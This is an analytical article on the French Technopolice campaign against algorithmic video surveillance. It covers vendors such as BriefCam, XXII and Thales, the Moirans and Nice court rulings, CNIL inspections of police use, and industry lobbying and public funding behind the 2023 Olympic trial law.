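# Technopolice's scrutiny of French video surveillance vendors

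## The campaign, the companies and the technology they sell

Technopolice is a French campaign against automated police surveillance in towns. La Quadrature du Net, a digital civil liberties association, launched it in September 2019 with the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation. *A Panopticon for All* (Le Mauff, 2026), a review of a book about police technology, reports that some thirty associations support the campaign, including a magistrates' union. The campaign mainly targets algorithmic video surveillance (VSA, after its French initials), which is software that analyses camera footage to detect, classify or search for people, objects or events. La Quadrature du Net (2025) calls for a total ban on VSA in a brochure.

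### Origins and aims

*Villes sous contrôle et technologisation du maintien de l’ordre* (Lecoquierre and Tréguer, 2021) traces the campaign to the end of 2017. In this interview, Marion Lecoquierre questions Félix Tréguer, a political scientist and a member of La Quadrature since 2009. Members had read in the press about a "Big Data Observatory" in Marseille, a project to combine data from the city, the state and private partners and to advise police on where to deploy. French media were then discussing facial recognition in China and predictive policing in the United States but, by Tréguer's account, overlooked similar projects in France.

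A friend suggested the name "Technopolice". A web search the next day showed that the Interior Ministry already used it for twice-yearly meetings between police, officials and manufacturers, but the activists adopted it anyway. In May 2019 they received an invitation to the ministry's next meeting, on the "social acceptability" of facial recognition. Tréguer says they attended and got valuable information about projects under way.

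The campaign's first aim was to break the secrecy around such projects. Its standard tool is the CADA request, which asks an authority for an administrative document. If the authority refuses or doesn't reply, the applicant can take the request to a national commission, the CADA. The campaign also runs a public forum and supports local groups. In its *Bilan d'activités 2024*, La Quadrature du Net records new groups in Lyon and the Paris area, and admits that mobilising people on the ground remains difficult.

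The campaign came to cover companies because Tréguer and his colleagues believe that industrial policy drives much of what towns install. They also object to the work that towns outsource to suppliers. The contract for the Marseille observatory, for example, required the supplier, Engie Ineo, to provide a lawyer to write the project's legal analyses, including those on personal data. Tréguer doubts that a lawyer paid by the company building the tool will show much zeal.

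Technopolice's *Projet de loi relatif aux Jeux Olympiques et Paralympiques de 2024* (2023), a dossier for members of parliament, argues that the private firms selling the software define what it can detect, and therefore what counts as "normal" or "abnormal" in public space. The campaign regards this as delegating public order to businesses with commercial aims. One of its examples is Evitech's Jaguar software. La Quadrature du Net reports that Jaguar treats frequent stops, groups and walking too slowly or too fast as suspicious.

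The claim is somewhat overstated, because buyers have a large say in which events trigger an alert. In Vannes, a technical document attached to the town's contract listed the postures for the software to recognise, such as walking, sitting and crouching. La Quadrature itself writes that companies often assemble their functions to suit what towns and police ask for. The companies have more control over which footage to train on, how to label it and which settings to apply, and they publish none of this. Gosselin and Latombe (2023), two deputies who want Parliament to regulate the technology, take a similar view in *Les enjeux de l’utilisation d’images de sécurité dans le domaine public*, where they locate the risk of discrimination in the parameters that an algorithm takes into account.

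### From footage to alert

A high-definition image is a grid of more than two million coloured pixels. The software finds statistical patterns in the pixels and attaches labels to them, such as "person" or "suitcase", without understanding what either is.

Technopolice describes how developers build this software. They start with a very large collection of images, many of which show things the model should learn to exclude. A model meant to recognise people on scooters, for example, also needs pictures of cyclists. People then label the images. During training, a mathematical function measures the model's error, and an optimisation algorithm repeatedly adjusts the model until the error falls to a level the developer accepts. The finished model can draw a box around whatever matches a label in new footage, and further models follow that box from frame to frame. Finally, a designer writes the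 rule that turns a detection into an alert, for instance when someone lies on the ground or a group gathers. An operator in the town's control room sees the alert and decides how to respond.

Some systems do not use the list of behaviours. These "end-to-end" models classify a scene as suspect or not in a single pass, and can flag unusual conduct they were not trained to recognise.

Human judgement enters at every stage, sometimes unnoticed. If the training footage of an offence happens to show many people in tracksuits, the model may treat a tracksuit as a sign of risk even though no designer chose that criterion. This example is hypothetical, but the mechanism is familiar in machine learning. The campaign also worries about models being reused. A developer who has trained a model to detect a person standing still in the road can sell the same model to detect someone standing still on the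 pavement, where police might use it against begging. Deleting the training footage does not prevent this, because the model keeps what the developer extracted from it.

The campaign objected when the town of Suresnes let the start-up XXII train its algorithms on the town's cameras. Footage of real streets is hard to get, so a town that opens its cameras to a supplier is offering something worth more than the price of the contract. Idemia, a French biometrics company, told Gosselin and Latombe in December 2022 that it collected data from employees who volunteered. It tested its algorithms with the help of an American standards agency, whose datasets it could not audit.

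### Alerts, searches and faces

Real-time analysis produces alerts while the cameras are filming. After-the-fact analysis searches recorded footage, usually for an investigation. An officer can search for every man in a yellow T-shirt and black trousers who crossed a given area in the past 24 hours, or condense hours of video into a few minutes.

The case for both rests on the limits of human attention. Interior Ministry officials told Gosselin and Latombe of research in which operators missed up to 45% of on-screen activity after 12 minutes of continuous watching, and up to 95% after 22 minutes. Thales, the defence and electronics group, told the deputies that Savari, a prototype it tested in Reims in 2020 and 2021, had cut the time needed to analyse footage by a factor of thirty. The deputies acknowledge that such assessments are hard to check.

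Technopolice rejects the distinction between live and recorded analysis, arguing that the same detection process produces both alerts and search results. This is fair as a technical point, but the consequences for the person on camera differ. An alert can bring a patrol to someone who has done nothing illegal, while a search can reconstruct that person's movements long afterwards.

Facial recognition software measures a face, turns the measurements into a signature and compares it with the signatures of known people. French police have had a legal basis for this since 2012 in their criminal records file, the TAJ, which holds photographs of 8 million people, according to La Quadrature du Net. Re-identification software builds a signature from a person's clothing, silhouette, height, skin colour and accessories, then looks for the same signature in footage from another camera or another time.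 It doesn't need a file of known people, and it gives the police a person's route but not their name.

The main legal dispute over re-identification is whether it uses biometric data, which has special protection under EU law. The definition covers physical, physiological or behavioural traits that, after technical processing, allow a person to be uniquely identified. A red shirt is not a bodily trait, and many people own one. La Quadrature focuses on the result, arguing that software that can pick one person out from others by physical or behavioural data has identified them, even if nobody knows their name. This argument is strong where the signature includes height, build or gait, but weaker where the software relies on clothes alone.

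### The companies

The campaign's classification of vendors draws on the work of Myrtille Picaud, a sociologist who studies the market for digital urban security. One group is large technology multinationals such as IBM, which equipped about thirty cameras in Toulouse. Another is established security and engineering firms such as Thales, which runs safe city projects (which join cameras, sensors and data analysis in one system) in Nice and La Défense, and SNEF, which installs VSA in Marseille. The other vendors are start-ups such as Wintics, Videtics, XXII and Two-I, and foreign suppliers, of which BriefCam is the best known in France.

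Some companies do not fit neatly into these categories. Orange Business, the corporate-services arm of the telecoms operator Orange, is hardly a start-up or a traditional security firm, and it relies on a partner, Ipsotek, for video analysis. ChapsVision entered the field partly by buying Deveryware. SNEF is an integrator, a firm that fits technology into a town's network. Tréguer points out that foreign products often reach French towns through integrators, which bid for the public contract and resell the equipment. Residents may therefore learn little about who wrote the software from the name on a contract.

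The table lists the owners that La Quadrature named in 2025 and the state holdings in Thales and Idemia that Tréguer described in 2021. Companies in this trade change hands often, so any of these entries may be out of date in 2026.

| Company | Owner or type of firm | Product or role | Where the campaign examined it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thales | French group with a large state holding | Safe city systems | Nice, La Défense |
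| Idemia | French group with a large state holding | Facial recognition, VSA research | Research project with the Paris police prefecture |
| SNEF | French integrator | Detection of "abnormal" behaviour | Marseille |
| Wintics | Paris start-up, founded in 2017 | Cityvision | Paris transport, Olympic trial |
| Videtics | Start-up near Nice | VSA for urban policing | Olympic trial |
| XXII | French start-up | Analysis of video streams | Suresnes |
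| Two-I | French start-up | Emotion detection, facial recognition, later counting | Nice trams, Metz football stadium |
| BriefCam | Israeli firm; Canon owns it | Video search and summaries, optional facial recognition | Roubaix, Moirans |
| Orange Business with Ipsotek | Orange; Atos (now Eviden) owns Ipsotek | VSA; Ipsotek also sells facial recognition | Olympic trial |
| ChapsVision | French holding company; owns Deveryware | VSA | Olympic trial, Deveryware's research with Paris police |

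The campaign's profiles are useful but not always careful. La Quadrature du Net lists Axis and Avigilon among French companies that offer facial recognition, although Axis is Swedish and Avigilon Canadian. Its figures for BriefCam are also inconsistent. In January 2023 Technopolice reported that at least 35 French towns had the software, while the later brochure gives as many as 200, citing a February 2023 article in *Le Monde diplomatique*. Because these estimates differ so widely despite being only weeks apart, neither is a reliable basis for measuring BriefCam's market share.

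The market figures should also be read with caution, because both cover far more than VSA. La Quadrature values the French security market at 34 billion euros, or 1.6% of GDP, citing a report Picaud published in 2021. That figure covers the whole security sector, and video is only one part of it. The campaign's other French figure, 1.7 billion euros, is an estimate of the video surveillance industry's revenue in 2022 by the CNIL, the French data protection authority, which La Quadrature cites via Gosselin and Latombe. Most of that industry's business consists of ordinary cameras and their installation.

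The campaign's only figure for VSA itself is a world total of more than 11 billion dollars in 2020, with growth of 7% a year. Gosselin and Latombe give the same total and attribute it to a consultancy's study of the "machine vision market". That term normally includes cameras that inspect goods on factory lines, so the total probably far overstates the trade in surveillance software. None of these figures gives the size of French VSA sales.

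### Two changes of direction

According to the campaign, XXII and Two-I have both moved towards products that provoke less opposition. La Quadrature du Net writes that XXII lost several security contracts and now promotes uses that look harmless, such as turning a traffic light red for cars when a pedestrian arrives. In October 2022, however, XXII told deputies that it was in regular contact with the Interior and Justice ministries about targeted analysis of footage from public cameras. The company was still seeking work from investigators at that time.

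Two-I has changed course more often. It began with emotion detection, which it tested in gendarmerie units and hoped to test on trams in Nice, though the tram trial never took place. It then tested facial recognition on football supporters in Metz. By January 2023 it had added a "hypervision" platform for managing a city remotely, and according to a later La Quadrature brochure, it was concentrating on statistical counting. La Quadrature treats the talk of "smart cities" as a cover and quotes neither company on its reasons. La Quadrature's underlying objection is that software that counts cars or detects pedestrians still analyses everyone in view.

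### The law before 2023

A simpler explanation for the appeal of counting is that it had a much firmer legal basis. Early in 2022 the CNIL consulted the public on what it calls "augmented" cameras. La Quadrature du Net's *S'opposer à la vidéosurveillance automatisée* (2022), the campaign's reply, named SNEF in Marseille, XXII in Suresnes and BriefCam in Roubaix. In its position, published that July, the CNIL accepted cameras that produce anonymous statistics with no direct operational purpose, and considered that operators could already deploy them without a specific legal framework. ActuIA, a trade publication, gives the example of Wintics's Cityvision, which counts metro passengers to direct them to emptier trains.

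On 19 July 2022 the CNIL stated that French law did not allow public authorities to use augmented cameras to detect and pursue offences. The reason is partly constitutional. CNIL (2024) explains that a public body may in some fields adopt its own act setting aside certain data protection rights, such as the right to object. It may not do so for police and justice purposes, because article 34 of the Constitution reserves those matters to the legislature. Only Parliament, not a mayor, could therefore authorise this use, and it first did so in May 2023 for the temporary Olympic trial.

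Gosselin and Latombe describe the earlier situation as a regrettable "legal void", while La Quadrature du Net holds that VSA was illegal whatever its use. The CNIL's reading supports La Quadrature on policing, because a public authority can restrict people's rights only if a law permits it. On statistical uses, La Quadrature goes further than the CNIL did. The CNIL's position was a supervisory authority's interpretation and had not yet been tested in court. La Quadrature writes that towns that already had the software kept a low profile and waited for the law to change.

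## What town documents, inspections and court cases show

Towns rarely announce that they have bought VSA, so the campaign's members usually start by looking for product names in council minutes and tenders. They then send CADA requests for contracts, meeting notes and user manuals. When these documents show signs of a breach of data protection law, La Quadrature du Net complains to the CNIL or goes to court. Some complaints are collective, including one that La Quadrature brought on behalf of 15,248 people against what it sees as the interior minister's gradual imposition of video surveillance.

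Such documents are good evidence of what a town bought and what the product can do, but much weaker evidence of which functions officers used and how often. The case of BriefCam, the video search software, shows how hard it is to find that out, even with the powers of an official inspector.

### The Moirans papers

Moirans is a small town in Isère, in south-eastern France. A resident learned from a report by the AN2V, a video surveillance trade association, that the town had BriefCam. He was astonished, because no council meeting had mentioned automated analysis. He describes his search in *Briefcam à Moirans (38)*, a thread on the Technopolice forum.

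The town answered his request only in part. It hid every passage on the cameras' locations, blacking out 52 pages of the technical specification, and even hid the positions of the signs that warn people about the cameras. In the maintenance contract, only the cover page was legible.

The material the resident could read described an ordinary camera contract, won by SPIE CityNetworks, a network and infrastructure company. The specification required software to control the cameras, store the footage and mask parts of the picture. It did not require automated analysis, apart from an ambiguous mention of functions built into the cameras, such as detecting when someone crosses a line. BriefCam first appears in the minutes of a meeting on 28 August 2018, after the town had awarded the contract. After the resident complained to the CADA that documents were missing, he received three more sets of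 minutes, which showed BriefCam in service from January or February 2019. He still received nothing about the software itself.

He concluded that a supplier can slip analysis software into a routine camera contract, and the papers support this for Moirans. He also suspected SPIE of doing the same in other towns but offered no evidence from other contracts.

### The Moirans judgment

The resident and La Quadrature sued on 5 August 2021. The mayor had never taken a formal decision to install BriefCam, so there was no obvious act for a court to annul. The Tribunal administratif de Grenoble (2025) inferred a decision from the meeting minutes, two letters from the mayor to the CADA and the report of a CNIL inspection. The town also argued that its opponents should have challenged the camera contract within two months of the award notice in April 2018. The judges rejected this argument because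 the contract did not cover software of this kind. The town therefore lost one of its main procedural defences because of the same vague tender that had kept the purchase out of public view.

Moirans filed BriefCam's user manual in its defence. The manual describes three modules. Review searches recorded footage, Research produces statistics and trends, and Respond sends alerts. The town said it used only Review, and that facial recognition required a licence to activate. To establish how the town used the software, the judges relied on the CNIL, whose inspectors had visited in November 2023. The software analysed recordings from 38 cameras. The municipal police used it mainly to investigate dumped rubbish and damaged street furniture, and to read number plates. It also served the gendarmerie, under an agreement with the state.

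Moirans argued that such limited use was not processing of personal data. The court disagreed, because the footage showed identifiable people and Review could do more than replay it. An operator can filter people by sex, height, clothing, colour or movement, follow someone from camera to camera by how similar they look, and adjust how close a match has to be.

On 24 January 2025 the court annulled the mayor's decision and ordered the town to stop using BriefCam immediately. It reasoned that automated analysis greatly increases what an authority can extract from footage, and so requires specific privacy safeguards. Moirans had defined no purpose for the software, set no limits on the types of data, the area covered or the duration, and made no provision for informing the public. The prefect's permission for the cameras did not cover algorithms. The judges did not rule on the remaining arguments,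 including the claim that BriefCam processes biometric data.

The campaign interprets the ruling more broadly. According to La Quadrature du Net's *Activity Report 2025* (2026), the court ruled that the software is illegal. La Quadrature du Net's *Justice finally finds Briefcam unlawful* adds that the decision contradicts the CNIL "head-on", even for criminal investigations. The CNIL had intervened in December 2024, days before the planned hearing, to argue that a town could lawfully use the software on recorded footage under certain conditions, such as when answering a formal request from investigators. In its written reply, La Quadrature du Net (2025) accused the CNIL of multiple errors of law.

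The judgment does not settle that dispute. The court condemned one town's use of BriefCam without a purpose or safeguards, and a town that had adopted both could argue that its case was different. But the order to stop made no exception for the gendarmerie's searches, which is a point in the campaign's favour.

### Marseille and Suresnes

Marseille's purchase was easier to see because the city's contract with SNEF openly covered the acquisition of "intelligent" video protection. The campaign could therefore challenge the contract in court. The local administrative court rejected the claim, and La Quadrature du Net (2023) appealed in August 2023, arguing among other things that the judges had not given sufficient reasons. The contract shows what Marseille set out to buy, but not how well the software worked or whether operators acted on its alerts.

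Suresnes gave XXII permission to train its algorithms, which shows that the company had access to the town's cameras. La Quadrature du Net raised this case, among others, with the CNIL. The permission doesn't show what XXII kept from the footage or which of its later products benefited.

### BriefCam in the national police

On 14 November 2023 Disclose, an investigative news organisation, reported that the national police had been using BriefCam illegally since 2015, and that officers "actively used" its facial recognition. Technopolice's document work contributed to the article, which credits La Quadrature with supplying the user manual. The Interior Ministry then ordered an internal inquiry, and the CNIL opened its own.

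*Usage de logiciels d'analyse vidéo par les services de la police* (Duthe, Girault and colleagues, 2024), the ministry's inquiry, confirmed part of the story. It reports that the police acquired BriefCam from 2015 and the gendarmerie from 2017. The police spent about 700,000 euros on 32 licences, and the gendarmerie spent 587,000 euros on a first order of 37 units. The police purchases did not follow a national plan. Officers in Seine-et-Marne discovered the product at Milipol, a security trade fair, tried it on loan from its French distributor, M2M Factory, and then bought it.

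The inspectors found little use of the software. Police services declared 177 uses between 2015 and 2023, nearly a third of them by one service in Toulouse, and seven of the 18 services equipped with it had used it at most once. The gendarmerie declared 386 uses for 2022 and 2023 alone. These totals are uncertain because BriefCam deletes its logs after 365 days and few services kept their own records, so the inspectors had to rely largely on officers' memories. Some of the inspectors' arithmetic is also careless. They give the police an average of eight uses a year, but their own total works out at about twenty.

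Investigators never mentioned BriefCam in case files, so court files do not show when they used it. They treated it as a kind of improved video recorder and never asked a magistrate for the authorisation that the law requires for "judicial cross-referencing software", the category in which the ministry eventually placed it. They added the original footage that the search had led them to, so a defendant would have had no way of knowing that software had picked out the images.

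The ministry took eight years to settle on this legal category, and the choice is debatable. The code of criminal procedure defines such software as a tool for exploiting and cross-referencing information on how offenders operate. Duthe and colleagues concede that a strict reading would require the software to cross-check different data, which BriefCam does not do. They prefer a broader reading, under which finding relevant images is enough. The CNIL accepts that video analysis software can fall into this category, but La Quadrature calls the interpretation far-fetched. The inspectors' concession suggests that La Quadrature's objection has some force, although the broader reading may still be right.

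The police and gendarmerie had broken the rules even as the ministry interpreted them. In its *Décision MED-2024-150 du 15 novembre 2024* (2024), a formal notice published that December, the CNIL found that they had used video analysis software for years without first sending the required declarations and impact assessments. The police declared BriefCam on 14 December 2023, a month after the Disclose article. The CNIL gave the ministry two months to supply the missing documents and to prevent the use of facial recognition. The ministry promised to comply, according to Biometric Update, a trade publication citing the news agency AFP.

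### Facial recognition by default

BriefCam did not offer facial recognition when the police first bought it. The publisher added the function in version 5.3, in November 2018. The campaign complains that it came switched on by default, and the CNIL largely agrees. The CNIL reports that an update brought facial recognition to the gendarmerie's criminal intelligence unit without any request from the ministry, and that some publishers, BriefCam in particular, seemed to activate it by default. Moirans's statement that the function needed a licence does not necessarily contradict this, because versions and licences varied between customers. In December 2023 BriefCam announced a version that let customers exclude the function completely.

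The official record contains one known use of facial recognition. The gendarmerie unit told the CNIL that it had used the function once, after the riots of summer 2023, apparently to search recorded footage. It played down the episode, saying that the function accepted a photograph of someone's back and so worked more like a search for similar appearance. The CNIL was not persuaded. A document annexed to the inspectorates' report seemed to confirm a search for a person by facial recognition in a criminal investigation, and the CNIL ruled that this was illegal. The CNIL dates the document to 10 January 2023, months before the riots. The year is probably a mistake for 2024, but if it is correct, the document must describe an earlier use.

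"One known use" is a minimum, because BriefCam's logs do not record which functions an officer activates and the unit had removed its equipment in March 2024, two months before the CNIL's inspectors arrived. Duthe and colleagues, who worked for the inspectorates of the ministry, police and gendarmerie, say they are certain that the services declared their uses in good faith, but they had no technical record to check those declarations against. The evidence shows that the function was available and that officers used it unlawfully at least once, but not that they "actively used" it, as Disclose reported, or that they used it only once.

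In November 2023 an urgent-applications judge at the Tribunal administratif de Caen (2023) ordered Cœur Côte Fleurie, a group of communes in Normandy, to delete the data from its use of BriefCam. The Ligue des droits de l'Homme and other groups had brought the case, which reached the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, the following month. The communes also commissioned CNPP, a security and risk-prevention body, to look for technical traces that would show whether they had used facial recognition, which a purchase contract alone could not have shown.

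### What towns may do

The campaign gives two conflicting counts of the towns that have BriefCam. Duthe and colleagues repeat Disclose's figure of more than a hundred towns and groups of communes, and note that court rulings had confirmed three: Nice, Roubaix and Cœur Côte Fleurie. Moirans is a fourth such case.

The CNIL inspected eight communes that used BriefCam or similar software, and sent formal notices to six. It did not find that any of them had used facial recognition. The CNIL's *Utilisation de BriefCam et d’autres logiciels d’analyse vidéo par l’État* (2024) sorts what it did find into three types of use:

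- Detecting likely offences or "abnormal" events, such as illegal parking or gatherings, is in principle forbidden.
- Producing statistics on how people and vehicles use an area is allowed if the town informs the public properly, which some had not done.
- Searching recorded footage to answer a formal request from investigators is allowed if the search is necessary and the system is secure.

Municipal police may not run such searches on their own initiative. Moirans's searches for people who dumped rubbish would probably have failed even the CNIL's more permissive standard. In practice, this limit is not always clear. Duthe and colleagues found that investigators sometimes ask municipal operators to check whether footage is worth seizing, and the operators may use their own software to do so before any formal seizure. The inspectors admit that this could raise legal questions.

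A ruling against Nice supports the campaign more firmly than the Moirans judgment does. The city wanted software to detect, in real time, cars parked illegally outside schools and alert the municipal police. In May 2025, the CNIL concluded that the law did not allow this. Nice challenged that opinion, relying on the provisions that permit cameras on public roads and arguing that its system was not "high-risk" under the EU's AI regulation. The Conseil d'État (2026) rejected the challenge on 30 January 2026. It held that permission to install cameras does not imply permission to analyse their images systematically by algorithm, and that no other provision authorised such processing.

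After this ruling, real-time VSA can no longer be defended as an extension of ordinary video surveillance, even for something as minor as parking. The effect on recorded footage is less clear, because the ruling concerned continuous real-time detection and did not cover the rules on criminal investigations. It names no supplier, so it is not a finding about Thales, which has run a safe city project in the same city.

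Towns have also turned to newer suppliers. *Vidéosurveillance algorithmique* (Jusquiame, 2026) reports that the municipal police in Toulouse tested software from Orasio. Florian Fournier, one of the company's founders, said on television in May 2025 that it was technically ready to find a person in live footage from a photograph, if the law ever allowed it. His claim about the company's abilities does not show that Toulouse tried that function.

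Veesion, which sells software for detecting shop theft, lost a challenge to the CNIL in June 2024. An amendment proposed in the Assemblée nationale would regulate shopkeepers' use of algorithmic cameras with rules modelled on the Olympic trial, including a decree issued after consulting the CNIL and training for the staff who see the alerts.

### Luggage and biometric data

The Grenoble judges did not have to decide whether re-identification uses biometric data, but Prevent PCP, a public contract with EU funding, raises the question directly. It brings together the rail company SNCF, the Paris transport authority RATP and a group of suppliers that includes Atos and ChapsVision. La Quadrature du Net complained about it to the CNIL in spring 2024, using information that the Technopolice group in Marseille had uncovered.

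The software is meant to detect abandoned luggage, but a suitcase on a platform may have an owner a metre away. According to La Quadrature, the companies therefore identify the owner and track that person's movements. It reports that the companies deployed such systems for months at the Gare du Nord and Gare de Lyon in Paris, and later at Marseille's Saint-Charles station.

The campaign regards this tracking as identification and the data as biometric. If it is right, French law allows police and justice authorities to process the data only when absolutely necessary, with suitable safeguards and, in most cases, a specific legal authorisation. The opposing view is that clothes and baggage are not bodily traits. This resembles the gendarmerie's reasoning when it compared BriefCam's facial recognition to a search for similar appearance.

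In its notice to the ministry, the CNIL warned that functions resembling biometric processing were still available in the ministry's software, and told the ministry to make sure that none relied on biometric data. It did not say whether matching by appearance relies on such data.

Prevent PCP could be unlawful even if its data are not biometric. An alert about a particular suitcase and its owner is not one of the statistical uses that the CNIL accepts, so outside the Olympic trial the operators would need another legal basis for it.

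## What lobbying and funding records show about industrial policy

Technopolice argues that VSA spread because the interests of vendors, politicians and police converged. It says the state promoted the technology to build a French industry, without any documented public need. In its January 2023 dossier, Technopolice told members of parliament that public bodies had spent years developing and testing VSA with manufacturers while doing what they could to avoid public debate. The campaign still holds this view. *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026), La Quadrature du Net's assessment of a new security law, states in its passage on VSA that companies have worked closely with officials for years.

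Public records of lobbying declarations, grants and draft laws confirm much of the campaign's account. They also show that the industry often failed to get what it wanted, and that the police had their own reasons for wanting VSA.

### What the industry asked for

The global security law of 25 May 2021 gave municipal police and transport security staff wider access to camera footage. *Le lobbying autour de la loi sécurité globale*, an analysis by HATVP, the authority that keeps France's lobbying register, counts 30 registered interest groups that declared lobbying on the law. Few of the requests it describes concern algorithmic video surveillance (VSA). A club of corporate security directors filed 33 of the 130 declarations, mainly about private guards, and the stun-gun maker Axon and its lobbyists filed another 13.

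AN2V, the video surveillance trade association, which had 140 industrial members, made the requests most closely related to VSA. It wanted trials of artificial intelligence in security, rules for sound detection and a legal framework for metadata, the descriptions that make footage searchable. Première Ligue, a professional sports body, asked for a trial of biometrics in stadiums. The national bar council lobbied against letting municipal police use footage from public cameras.

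The deputies in charge of the bill heard AN2V's representatives in October 2020 and asked them for a note on their priorities, but HATVP's summary of the final law does not mention artificial intelligence, sound detection or metadata. The law did make it easier to set up shared control rooms, which came close to AN2V's request that local authorities pool their equipment. The register cannot show whether AN2V's lobbying produced that result, because it records groups' requests but not lawmakers' reasons for agreeing to them.

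AN2V complained that the law fell well short of what the profession needed. The complaint appears in the contributions to *Pour un usage responsable et acceptable par la société des technologies* (Mis, 2021), a report to the prime minister by Jean-Michel Mis, a deputy in the governing party. The association asked for a legal framework for large-scale trials and wanted to deploy facial recognition at the 2023 Rugby World Cup and the Olympics. It also thought it would "obviously be a plus" if large public tenders used French companies.

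AN2V also passed on requests from its members. Foxstream, a small French company, proposed wording for a law that would let approved French and European firms develop products using footage from any public or private body that agreed. This would have given a legal basis to arrangements like the one XXII had with Suresnes. Videtics, which later took part in the Olympic trial, complained that the lack of rules on metadata made its products very hard to deploy in France.

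AN2V, the vendors' trade association, openly told Mis that the internal security code covered only images, not metadata, and that this gap rather suited the industry because nobody talked about it. But it wanted the gap closed. This only partly fits the campaign's picture of companies avoiding debate. Some vendors had sold products under uncertain rules, but by 2021 the uncertainty was also losing them business, and AN2V was asking Parliament to legislate.

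In June 2021 the strategic committee of the security industries, which represents the sector in dealings with the state, asked for 20 million euros for trials that year, a government decree authorising them, and contracts with the industry by the end of September. The table compares the main requests with what followed.

| Who asked | Request | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| AN2V | Pooling of security equipment, notably by département | The 2021 law made shared control rooms easier to set up |
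| AN2V | Large-scale trials of artificial intelligence | Nothing in 2021; the 2023 law allowed a limited trial |
| AN2V | Facial recognition at the Olympics | The 2023 law excluded it |
| Première Ligue | Trial of biometrics in stadiums | Nothing in 2021; the 2023 law excluded biometric identification |
| Security industries committee | 20 million euros for trials in 2021 | The state committed 25 million euros by December 2021 |
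| Security industries committee | A decree in 2021 authorising trials | Parliament authorised real-time VSA in May 2023 |
| National bar council | No access to public camera footage for municipal police | The 2021 law granted access, within their own area |

The industry had more success securing funding than legislation. Lobbying alone does not explain the funding, because the interior minister had already proposed the sum to the president in a letter that the committee's request cited. As Technopolice argues, the ministry and the companies both wanted the funding.

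### Public money

The 25 million euros came from the recovery plan, according to *Les grands événements, olympiades de la sécurité urbaine numérique ?*, a December 2021 article by Picaud, the sociologist whose work the campaign uses to classify vendors. The money paid for trials of "innovative" security equipment at events such as the Roland-Garros tennis tournament and football matches.

Only part of this can have gone to VSA. In *Sécuriser les JOP 2024*, Julie Mercier, the Interior Ministry's director for security companies and partnerships, describes the 200 trials the ministry ran between 2021 and early 2023. Image analysis and crowd management were two of the seven themes, and the trials also covered subjects such as cybersecurity, drones, explosives and security on the water.

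Research grants give the campaign more direct evidence. According to La Quadrature, the national research agency granted more than one million euros in 2019 to a project on which Idemia, Thales and Deveryware worked with the Paris police prefecture. The state partly owned two of the companies it was funding, holding about a quarter of Thales and, through the public investment bank Bpifrance, a minority stake in Idemia.

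In 2020 the agency issued a call for research on security at the Olympics and chose six projects, each eligible for up to 500,000 euros. Technopolice exaggerates in describing this as several million euros for VSA. Picaud puts the whole budget at 2.8 million euros and reports that half of it concerned crowd movements. One project planned to detect unusual situations from mobile phone data and Twitter, and others combined biometric identification with access control. Through this call, the state was still paying for research into surveillance that the law did not yet allow the police to use.

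The state created the interministerial crime prevention fund in 2007, and it has directly subsidised towns' cameras ever since. Technopolice quotes the Interior Ministry's guidance of 11 February 2022, which gave priority to projects that improved the technology. The guidance referred to a national strategy that encouraged trials of automated image processing, for example to detect unusual crowd movements, sudden screams, intrusions or fires.

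The guidance also required such trials to stay within legal limits, but those limits were already in serious doubt. The government had consulted the Conseil d'État in 2021 on a special law for this kind of analysis at major events, and in July 2022 the CNIL concluded that police needed a law to use augmented cameras. The ministry was encouraging towns to try a technology while the government was still looking for a legal basis to use it itself. This is the campaign's best evidence that the state promoted VSA.

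The fund is weaker evidence of a policy favouring French companies. The passage that Technopolice quotes sets no condition on the supplier's nationality, so a town could in principle have used a grant to buy BriefCam. Technopolice also does not say what share of the fund went to analysis software.

The dossier's figures for cameras are hard to reconcile. It states that the fund pays a large share of installation costs, but also that the ministry planned 15,000 new cameras for the Olympics with 44 million euros from the fund. It puts the cost of a camera to a town at 25,000 to 40,000 euros, so the fund would have covered roughly 7 to 12% of the purchase price.

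### From the sector contract to the 2023 law

State officials wanted to change the law before the industry reached its agreement with the government. In February 2019, Picaud attended a meeting about Olympic security at the prefecture of the Paris region. A senior official from the prime minister's defence and security secretariat told the audience that they had to remove the legal obstacles to trials in real conditions. He wanted to find a suitable bill within eighteen months, and gave facial recognition as an example of what he hoped to test.

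The state and the industry signed the security industries sector contract in January 2020. The signatories were the interior minister, a junior economy minister and Marc Darmon, who chaired the industry's council and was deputy chief executive of Thales. The contract aimed to make French industry the world leader in security for the "smart city". The first of its five projects was security at the Olympics and other major events.

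By then, a joint group of officials, companies and Olympic organisers was already at work. At workshops in December 2019, it chose six priorities, including access control, drones and cybersecurity. None was specifically named as the detection of dangerous situations in crowds, but the industry included this in a shorter list of three in its contribution to Mis, alongside command software and cybersecurity. This suggests that companies helped move crowd analysis up the agenda, though officials may have counted it under one of the original six priorities.

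Industrial policy was an acknowledged aim of the law, alongside police needs. The clearest official statement of the law's purpose is in *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025), by the Comité d'évaluation, which Parliament created to assess the Olympic trial. It reports that the law was meant to create a legal framework for an effective and ethical French model of artificial intelligence. The framework was to be "motivating" for French industry and to provide tools that the security forces considered necessary.

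A note in the same report describes talks between late 2020 and summer 2021 as a continuation of the sector contract. The participants were the government's Olympic delegation, the defence and security secretariat, Interior Ministry departments and the president of the CNIL. They wanted French technologies that would be useful at the Games and respect individual freedoms. The note names no company at these talks. The CNIL president's presence is weak evidence that the regulator had taken the industry's side, since a government planning such a law would normally consult the data protection authority. A year later, the CNIL held that existing law did not permit what the ministry wanted.

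Mis delivered his report in September 2021, and his fifth recommendation took up the proposal from government departments. The government then drafted a provision for a bill on criminal responsibility and internal security, leaving out facial recognition. The Conseil d'État recommended strict limits in its opinion of 12 October 2021, but the authorisation came only with the Olympic law of 19 May 2023.

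The ministry's link with the industry continued into the trial itself. Mercier's directorate, created in summer 2023, replaced the ministry's office for partnerships with the security industry. She chaired the trial's steering committee and was its only member allowed to sit among the users' representatives on the Comité d'évaluation. The official responsible for partnerships with vendors could therefore help assess a trial she was steering, although the Comité's independent chair and separate group of independent members limited her influence.

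### The case for French suppliers

The industry's main argument for domestic suppliers is control. The strategic committee told Mis that France needed its own technology wherever a foreign supplier could spy on users, cut off the service or manipulate the results. Its example was software with a secret instruction to ignore certain events. The worry is reasonable, because a town or police force that cannot inspect the code has no easy way to rule this out.

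The committee also argued on economic grounds that if the state kept buying abroad, French firms would eventually disappear, leaving it with no alternative to foreign suppliers. It listed purchases it considered mistakes, including data analysis software from the American company Palantir in 2016 and body cameras from Motorola. AN2V added that foreign competitors could test their products in real conditions while French companies could not, and that the gap would soon be impossible to close.

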